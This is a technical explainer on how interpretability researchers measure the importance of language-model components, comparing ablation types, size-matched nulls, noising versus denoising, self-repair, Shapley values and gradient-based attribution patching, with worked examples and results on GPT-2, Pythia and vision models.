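$$\mathbb{E}_V[L(V)] \;\ge\; \min_v L(v) = L(a^*)$$

since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value. Zero and mean ablation are the special cases in which $V$ always takes one value, and resample ablation is a case in which $V$ is random. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement depends on the prompt.

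If the metric were the logit difference, the "best" constant might raise it above its original value. Li and Janson avoid this by measuring distance from the full model's predictions, which is zero before ablation and can't go lower. Under this measure, a head that normally pushes the model away from the right answer still gets a positive score, because removing it changes the predictions.

### Results on indirect object identification

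Li and Janson applied six kinds of ablation to each of the 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each IOI prompt with random ones. They also tested the version of mean ablation that averages over these altered prompts.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Mean loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, median component |
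|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

For the median component, optimal ablation did a ninth as much damage as zero ablation and a third as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the prompt than zero or the mean. If they are right, most of what zero and mean ablation measure on this task is harm caused by the replacement value.

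The correlations need careful interpretation because counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth. It changes only the names in a sentence and keeps the grammar, so it scores components by their role in processing names. Zero ablation also removes whatever a component contributes to every IOI prompt, so a correlation of 0.590 is about what one might expect from a broader measure. The result does show that optimal ablation comes closest to counterfactual ablation without needing matched prompts, which are hard to construct for many tasks.

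For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation is 88.9% as large as the loss from counterfactual ablation, but the average loss across all components is only about 12% as large (0.0035 against 0.0296). The two losses must therefore differ most for some of the components with large counterfactual losses, which are near the top of the counterfactual ranking.

### Is optimal ablation the canonical choice?

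Li and Janson call optimal ablation, in a certain sense, the canonical way to measure importance. They start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They argue that when two total ablations cause different amounts of damage, the smaller amount must be the better measure, because the component is equally absent in both and its absence cannot explain the extra damage.

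This is a good argument about one kind of importance, the value of a component's information about the prompt. Optimal ablation measures that value and leaves out any fixed contribution that a constant can supply. In the example of $P + 3Q$, the optimal constant for $P$ is 10, so $P$ scores zero and the entire effect of zero ablation counts as spoofing. But the model's output still depends on that 10, so an engineer who plans to delete $P$ without putting a constant in its place should use the score from zero ablation.

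The information a constant can replace depends on the prompts used to fit it. Li and Janson fit theirs on IOI prompts, so it can include anything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. A head that supplies only that fact would score near zero on IOI but might score highly on ordinary text.

They searched for circuits on IOI and ablated everything outside them. With 1,000 connections in the circuit, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. The comparisons with mean and resample ablation were bound to favour optimal ablation, because its constants are fitted to reduce the loss. A comparison with the circuit that researchers had earlier worked out by hand is more informative. Under the other ablations, an automated search found circuits with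 fewer connections and a loss 84% to 85% lower than the handmade one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower. If the handmade circuit is roughly right, the other ablations made it look much worse than it was.

Li and Janson also used optimal constants to locate where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city in which the Eiffel Tower stands. Earlier work had added random noise to the words that name the subject, then restored parts of the model to find which ones recovered the answer. With noise, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With optimal constants instead, the peak was 42.6%, in layers 30 to 34. The higher peak is partly a product of the method, because Li and Janson fitted each constant to maximise recovery. But that fitting should also have raised the scores of unimportant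 layers, and the average for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The fitting therefore doesn't explain the sharper contrast between layers as easily as it explains the higher peak.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Each component needs its own constant, which Li and Janson fit by gradient descent starting from the mean, with separate values for different token positions. A poor fit makes a component look more important than it is. When several components are ablated together, the best constant for each depends on which others are ablated, so a search that tests many candidate circuits would have to refit the constants for each one.

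Spoofing may also remain, because if a component always conveys something definite, there may be no constant that represents uncertainty. A fitted constant might even switch on a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity, but GPT-2 small does have spare mechanisms for IOI, called backup heads. They concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure of importance is the correct one.

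### Where the choice matters less

Several studies have found that the replacement value makes little difference. Most of them removed a set of components chosen beforehand and did not rank components individually.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on five models with mean ablation, taking the mean over corrupted prompts. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zero ablation of these heads lowered performance by 40.6% and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

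The top-ranked component can also stay the same when the replacement value changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups, with each layer's attention heads forming one group and its MLP another, and tests them on recalling facts. The first layer's MLP ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or the output on another prompt, although the size of the effects changed.

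The replacement value matters more when researchers keep a circuit and replace the rest of the model than when they remove the circuit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three common replacements (zero, mean and resample) agreed to within seven percentage points when used to remove a circuit. When the circuit was kept and the rest of the model replaced, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. The zero-ablation figure is higher because zeroing the rest of the model also removes the components that push against the predicted token, not because of the circuit. The token's logit can then end up higher than in the intact model.

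The replacement value can even change which attribution method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods by patching in outputs from another prompt, then repeats the test with zeros. The gradient-based methods that did well in the first test did much worse in the second.

### Size-matched nulls

Because of spoofing, almost any disturbance of the same size in the same place might do as much damage as the ablation. A size-matched null tests this with a random disturbance that has the same magnitude as the ablation but is unrelated to what the component computed.

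Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used such nulls on a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, an alternative to attention that processes a sequence step by step. The procedure for one block is as follows:

1. Replace the block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$ over 256 reference images, and record the drop in accuracy. This adds the disturbance $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream.
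2. Shuffle the entries of $\Delta$ into a random order, which keeps its length but scrambles its direction. Add the shuffled version to the block's original output instead, and record the drop again.
3. Repeat with ten different shuffles and average the results.
4. Subtract the average null damage from the real damage. The difference, which Kousar and Zia call the content effect, is the part that depends on what the block computed.

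They ran this on 50,000 images. In the smallest model, the real and null damage had a rank correlation of 0.83 across 12 blocks. Four of the blocks show what the null adds, with all figures in percentage points of accuracy:

| Block | Damage from mean ablation | Damage from the null | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| L2B5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| L2B0 | 0.28 | 0.20 | +0.08 |
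| L3B3 | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |

L2B4 would rank as the most important block in a standard ablation study, but random disturbances of the same size did at least as much damage there. Its rank therefore reflects a fragile position in the network and is little evidence about what the block computes. L3B3 ranked only eighth by damage, but was the only block whose content effect remained statistically significant after correction for testing 12 blocks.

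Resampling gave almost the same order as mean ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but did significantly more damage in seven blocks. Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage to the size of the change, since a resampled output is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the original as the mean is. Squaring that ratio gives the factor of two in the variance formula above, so agreement between mean and resample ablation does not rule out a purely positional ranking.

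Comparing real ablations with their nulls can detect content effects. In DeiT-Small, a classifier with only attention blocks, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls. Ablating MambaVision's blocks also does little damage overall, averaging 0.34 points in the smallest model against 2.1 in DeiT-Small, which leaves less room for a difference between real and null ablations. As a share of the damage, content effects in the smallest MambaVision model were about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier.

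A null is also a replacement, however, so it can cause spoofing of its own. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small, which badly disrupts some networks. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null that keeps each entry in place and flips its sign at random, and for MambaVision it led to the same conclusion. Neither null controls for direction, so a block may show a content effect only because later layers are sensitive to the direction of its output.

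Most ablation studies use weaker controls, such as removing the same number of random components. Huang compared the top five heads with 1,000 random draws of other heads, some matched by layer, and found that the top five had a much larger effect on new prompts. This shows that the heads are unusual, but not whether the effect comes from their content or from the size of the disturbance. The results of controls that match only the number of components can also depend on the replacement value. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues used zero ablation, accuracy fell by 7.6% for their selected units and by 1.7% for the same number of random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9% and 5.8%, so most of the difference disappeared. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a stricter control for sparse autoencoder features, which adds random features to the comparison set until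 their combined contribution to the residual stream is as large as that of the features being tested.

A block may compute something important even if removing it lowers accuracy no more than its null does. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks of the smallest model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate drops. Applying nulls to the same six blocks, with one shared shuffle per stage so that their disturbances still lined up, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. The attention blocks evidently carry a good deal of content together, and ablating them one at a time misses most of it.

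## Why do removing a component and restoring it give different answers?

Noising tests whether a behaviour needs a component, and denoising tests whether restoring the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. A component can be enough without being needed if another one does the same job, or needed without being enough if it only works together with others. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates, and warn that noising and denoising are not symmetric.

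### A model with a redundant pair

Suppose a model's metric depends on three components:

$$y = (a + b - ab) + 0.4c$$

Each component outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The part in brackets is an OR gate, which equals 1 if at least one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The metric is therefore 1.4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

Noising $a$ leaves the bracket at 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the metric stays at 1.4 and $a$ scores 0. The same is true of $b$. Noising $c$ lowers the metric to 1, for a score of 0.4. Restoring either $a$ or $b$ alone in the corrupted run raises the metric from 0 to 1, while restoring $c$ alone raises it to 0.4.

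The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$. On the clean prompt $b$ is 1, so the gradient is 0. On the corrupted prompt $b$ is 0, so the gradient is 1. Integrated gradients moves all three components from 0 to 1 together, so the gradient for $a$ falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Denoising | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
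| Gradient on the clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Noising ranks $c$ first and denoising ranks it last, although both calculations are exact. The noising scores account for only 0.4 of the 1.4 difference in the metric between the two prompts. Removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the metric by the remaining 1, an effect that no test removing one component at a time can detect.

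### A model that needs both parts

Replacing the OR gate with an AND gate reverses the pattern. If $y = ab + 0.4c$, noising either $a$ or $b$ lowers $y$ by 1, while restoring either one alone in the corrupted run does not change $y$. The noising scores for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are now 1, 1 and 0.4, and the denoising scores are 0, 0 and 0.4. Removing $a$ and $b$ together also lowers $y$ by 1, which is half the sum of their separate noising scores.

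Integrated gradients again gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The gradient for $a$ is now $b$, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and so still averages 0.5. A researcher cannot tell from these scores alone whether the model would still work without $a$.

AND gates also arise when one component feeds another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising identifies the head, the neuron and the vectors of both input words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already includes the head's effect. A high denoising score for a late component is therefore not evidence that the components before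 it are unimportant.

### The gap between noising and denoising in language models

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap as an interaction between a component and the rest of the model. Subtracting the denoising score from the noising score gives

$$\text{gap}(c) = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow a_c(x')) - m(x';\, c \leftarrow a_c(x)) + m(x')$$

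The gap for $a$ and $b$ is −1 in the OR example and +1 in the AND example, while the gap for $c$ is 0 in both. They prove that the gap can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts, how much the information that bypasses the component changes, and how sharply curved the metric's response is. The gap is zero if the effects of the component and of everything around it add together.

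The theory predicts that noising and denoising should rank components similarly when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this when they patched every head exactly. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising was 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, it was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The lowest correlation, 0.10, was in GPT-2 XL on a task about completing a range of years.

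Noising and denoising missed different parts of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had identified 26 heads in this circuit by removing heads both singly and in groups. One of these, a name mover (a head that copies the right name to the output), had the highest denoising score of all 144 heads, at 2.58, but ranked only 12th by noising, at 0.29. Four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising and between 15th and 128th by noising.

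Nine heads help to identify the repeated name. Noising ranked all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. When the corrupted prompt has three different names, restoring one of these heads does little because the heads it works with still have corrupted inputs.

Noising and denoising can agree closely even when the ranking is incomplete. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, they ranked the heads in nearly the same order, but noising left out four of the nine heads, including one it had ranked second with the other corruption. The clean and corrupted prompts both contained a repeated name, so those heads' behavior differed less between them.

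### The theorem on patching and ablation

Patching and ablation can also disagree when components do not interact at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model that chooses between two answers according to the sign of a score:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly component $i$ is active on prompt $x$, $\beta_i$ is the fixed weight of that activity in the score, and $s_0$ is everything else. The theorem assumes that each component writes in a fixed direction and that these contributions add. It also assumes that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the result. Let $x_A$ be a prompt with a positive score and $x_B$ one with a negative score. The two interventions on $x_B$ then change its score by

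$$\text{patching from } x_A:\ \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big) \qquad \text{ablation}:\ -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

The patching effect depends on the difference in a component's activity between the two prompts. The ablation effect depends on its activity on only one of them, here $x_B$, so either effect can be large when the other is zero. With a weight of 1, a component whose activity is 5 on both prompts has a patching effect of 0 and an ablation effect of −5. If its activity is 5 on $x_A$ and 0 on $x_B$, the patching effect is 5 and the ablation effect is 0.

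The two tests can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same components. Suppose two components each have a weight of 1 and an activity of 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$, and $s_0$ is zero. The score is then 2 on $x_A$ and −1 on $x_B$. Patching either component from $x_A$ into $x_B$ raises the score on $x_B$ to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either one on $x_B$ raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer stays the same.

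Khemais attributes this result to redundancy, but a single component can also produce it. With one component of the same strength and $s_0 = -0.5$, the scores are 0.5 and −1, and patching again flips the answer while ablation doesn't. The cause is the difference between a contrast and a level, which also made zero and mean ablation disagree in the earlier example of $P + 3Q$. Noising and denoising always give the same score in this additive model, so the theorem does not explain the OR and AND examples, where the disagreement comes from the product $ab$.

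The experiments in this paper use only small transformers trained on synthetic lookup tasks. Khemais leaves the test on a real pretrained model to a companion analysis and describes its result as mixed. In one of the small transformers, patching the first layer's MLP flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but the model still answered 57% of questions of the affected type correctly after a weight edit removed the corresponding signal. When Khemais removed 39 different sets of components from five models, the theory predicted the models' answers less well where the interactions it leaves out were larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 cases failed when Khemais applied it to all 39. These models have no normalisation before the output, so the assumption of a linear score holds exactly, unlike in ordinary language models.

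### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

A component's direct effect is the change in the model's output when that component changes and all the others keep their original outputs. Its total effect also includes the effects of any resulting changes in later components. Ablation measures the total effect, while a component's direct contribution to a logit gives the direct effect, apart from normalisation.

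The total effect of removing a component is often smaller than its direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the components that depend on it. This happens because of self-repair, in which later components change their outputs and compensate for the loss. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

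Wang and colleagues had found backup heads in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for an athlete's sport. They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of all later layers changed.

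Two changes made up for much of the loss. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches models to repair themselves. The model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout is not required.

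In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and general text. In their main experiment, they ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens, and they repeated the measurement in models from several families. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

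Some of this repair involves no other head or MLP block. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and every remaining contribution is scaled up. For a head in the last layer, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

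where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.31, although nothing in the model has taken over the head's job.

The size of this effect depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes roughly 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair, and they treat it as only a rough indication.

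They also argue that self-repair should do limited harm to the search for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and should still stand out even if ablation understates their effect. This argument is weaker for components near a cut-off, whose ranking may depend on how much the model compensates for the loss of each one.

### Self-repair and model size

More recent measurements suggest that the amount of repair can depend strongly on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied IOI in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and separated the response into three parts. The first came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict and have less to suppress once the retrieval heads are zeroed. The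 second came from all remaining heads and MLP blocks, and the third from normalisation.

To compare the models, they estimated how each would respond to a loss of 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, the three parts together restored about 0.55, which left the logit difference slightly higher than before. Ablation would therefore make these heads look mildly harmful, even though they supply the right answer. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not restored.

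Much of the difference came from copy suppression, which normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. Ablation scores for the same kind of head therefore can't be compared directly between two models. But the trend with size may not hold for other tasks. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they ablated whole layers and used factual prompts.

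### Backups or counterweights?

A small total effect has two possible explanations, which have different implications for a ranking. A backup may take over when the main component is removed, or a later component may have been offsetting the main one's effect all along and stop once that effect is gone. Rushing and Nanda give an example of offsetting in which one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3.

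The total effect of 0.3 accurately measures what the component added to the output, and its direct effect of 1 is misleading. If the model had a backup, the same two numbers would mean that the component supplied the full 1 and that something else replaced most of it. Direct and total effects alone can't distinguish these cases.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair is the release of a standing counterweight. They studied four chat models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal that separated true statements from false ones. Instead of simply removing this signal, they set it to several levels between its normal value and its value for the opposite answer, and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit:

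$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The signal level $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal falls below some threshold, while a counterweight should respond in proportion to the change in signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the unit's support for the answer grew as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three levels, and these lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the levels they had held back.

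This is good evidence against a sudden switch for the units they tested. However, they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so 52 out of 68 is weak evidence of how common counterweights are in general. The line also holds only within the normal range of the signal. A unit with a negative slope may still support the answer in the intact model, in which case it is also a backup, but a gradual one.

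Components often oppose each other even when nobody has intervened on the model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of the seven model families they examined. But the effect is absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the self-repair researchers have found there.

### Removing components together

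Joint ablation can reveal redundancy that separate ablations miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference on IOI fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also removed the eight documented backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' separate effects.

The interaction between two components measures how far their joint effect departs from that sum. If $E$ is the fall in the metric when a researcher removes the listed components, then

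$$I(i,j) = E(i,j) - E(i) - E(j)$$

For $a$ and $b$ in the OR example this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and in the AND example it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive value indicates redundancy here, and a negative one indicates that each component needs the other. (The signs are the reverse of those for the gap between noising and denoising.)

A gap between a component's noising and denoising scores shows that the component interacts with something but doesn't identify what. Measuring pairwise interactions can test whether it interacts with a particular component. For example, the four backup heads have high denoising scores and low noising scores, which suggests that they substitute for the name movers. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the effect of three of these four heads barely changed, with interactions of at most 0.02. The effect of another documented backup head rose from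 0.05 to 0.31.

Even a complete set of pairs leaves out interactions among three or more components, which can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so removing more components does not always do more damage. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is present but push towards the wrong name when it is absent.

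Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by starting from a set of heads that a researcher already considers important. They measure each remaining head's effect with that set present, measure it again with the set removed, and rank the heads by how much their effect increases. This increase includes interactions of every order between the head and the set.

They also prove that some information of this kind cannot be obtained from the intact model, because a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. In the OR example, $b$ has the same noising score and clean gradient as a component that does nothing, but once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the output by 1.

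On IOI, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for single ablation. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage they do. The method was much weaker at predicting repair more generally, with a mean rank correlation of only 0.12 with measured repair across 12 tests covering four kinds of head. It also requires a good starting set, which a researcher may have chosen from the ranking that is in doubt.

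### Shapley values

A Shapley value divides the joint effect among the components without requiring a starting set. The researcher removes all the components one at a time in some order, records the extra damage from each removal, and averages each component's figure over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[E(\text{earlier} \cup \{i\}) - E(\text{earlier})\big]$$

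where "earlier" is the set of components removed before $i$. In the OR example, removing $a$ costs 0 if $b$ is still there and 1 if $b$ is already gone. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so $a$ scores 0.5, as does $b$, and $c$ scores 0.4. The scores always add up to the effect of removing everything, here 1.4. They match integrated gradients in this example because $y$ is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed, but in general the two methods differ.

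The table shows how quickly the cost grows for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The counts are for one prompt.

| Measurement | Forward passes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 145 | Redundancy |
| Each head with and without one set of three | 284 | Interactions that do not involve the set |
| Each head and every pair | 10,441 | Interactions among three or more heads |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | About 144,000 | Whether heads are redundant or need each other |
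| Every possible subset | About $2 \times 10^{43}$ | How to divide a joint effect among heads |

Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset of heads, so researchers estimate them from a sample of removal orders, which adds sampling error. Most removals also happen after many other heads have already been removed, so harm from the replacement values can accumulate.

A Shapley value also does not distinguish whether a component is necessary or sufficient. In the AND example, removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 if $b$ is present and by 0 if $b$ has already been removed, so $a$ again scores 0.5. The pairwise interaction would distinguish the two models, but it is lost when the Shapley value averages these two effects.

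The ranking also depends on how many copies of a component there are. If the OR gate had a third input identical to $a$ and $b$, removing the three one at a time would have no effect until the last was removed, and each would score 0.33. Component $c$ would still score 0.4, so it would move from last place to first although its role had not changed. Scoring the three copies as a group would give the group a value of 1 and return it to first place.

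## When do gradients misjudge the effect of an intervention?

Noising and denoising can rank components differently even when a researcher computes both exactly. Attribution patching adds error because it extrapolates each effect linearly. It can give a near-zero score to a component with a large effect.

### The estimate as a Taylor expansion

Let $a$ be a component's output, $\delta$ the change that a patch makes to it, and $m(a)$ the metric as a function of that output, with all later layers recomputed. By Taylor's theorem,

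$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \underbrace{\nabla m(a)\cdot\delta}_{\text{attribution patching}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + R$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. The curvature term measures how far the response bends away from a straight line along the patch, and $R$ contains the effects of third order and above. Zhang and Wang show that if the Hessian changes along the patch at a rate of at most $\kappa$, then $|R|$ is at most $\kappa\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

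Halving the patch halves the first term, but it divides the curvature term by four and the bound on $R$ by eight. The estimate is therefore accurate for small enough patches. But a patch's size depends on how much the component's output differs between two prompts, and that difference may be large. Nanda found the approximation decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream.

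### Saturation

A function saturates where it becomes nearly flat. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1 and saturates at both ends. Suppose a patch moves $z$ from 6 to −1. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.269, a change of −0.73. The gradient at $z = 6$ is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change in $z$, −7, gives an estimate of −0.017, which is 42 times too small.

Starting from −1 produces the opposite error, an overestimate. The gradient there is 0.197, so the estimate for moving to 6 is 1.38, nearly twice the true change of 0.73. The estimates for the two directions differ by a factor of 80, although the true changes are the same size.

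An attention head computes a query at the current token and a key and a value at each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key is that token's score. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. If one score changes while the others stay fixed, that token's weight follows a sigmoid. When a head attends almost entirely to one token, that token's weight is close to 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat and its gradient is close to zero.

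The same problem occurs at the bottom of the curve. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when its score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.01, this is a rise of 4.6, which brings the weight to about 0.5, while a straight-line estimate gives only 0.06.

### Cancellation between paths

A component's direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs, for instance because later components self-repair. Suppose the component raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. A 10% error on one path therefore becomes a 90% error in the score.

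### The two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\*, a modified form of attribution patching, to reduce both kinds of error. The first repair applies when the component is a query or a key. Instead of following the gradient through the softmax, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. For a query $q$ with the value $q'$ on the corrupted prompt, the score is

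$$\text{score}(q) = \big(A(q') - A(q)\big)\cdot\nabla_{A}\, m(x)$$

where $A(q)$ is the set of attention weights that the query produces with the clean prompt's keys. In the sigmoid example, the change in the attention weight would now be the true −0.73. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

This repair doesn't help when the component is a head's output. The difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts already includes any change in its own attention, so the remaining errors come from later heads and MLP blocks. Attention also isn't always the main route for an effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching an entire hidden state.

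The second repair, GradDrop, disrupts cancellation. It computes the estimate once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and then combines the absolute values:

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\text{estimate for } c \text{ without layer } \ell\,\big|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer blocks all of its effects.

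Suppose the component in the cancellation example belongs to a model with 24 layers. Dropping its own layer gives 0, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is 1.22/23 = 0.053. This is about half of the true 0.1 but five times the original estimate, which may be enough for the component to be shortlisted for exact patching.

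GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. To check whether cancellation explained GradDrop's gains, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose ranks GradDrop corrected most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have been between two indirect paths.

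### Tests on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored single neurons in one set of tests, and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in another, treating each token position separately. The prompts included one IOI pair, a pair asking which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, and two unrelated texts. They also used two larger sets, one with 120 IOI pairs and one in which the next word was "a" or "an". The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

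They compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. This cost includes computing the estimates and then patching components exactly, in estimated order, until all of the true top $K$ have appeared. The alternatives were:

- patching components one at a time without a prior estimate;
- patching random subsets, and comparing the average effect of subsets with and without each component;
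- patching components in blocks, then searching the blocks with the largest effects first.
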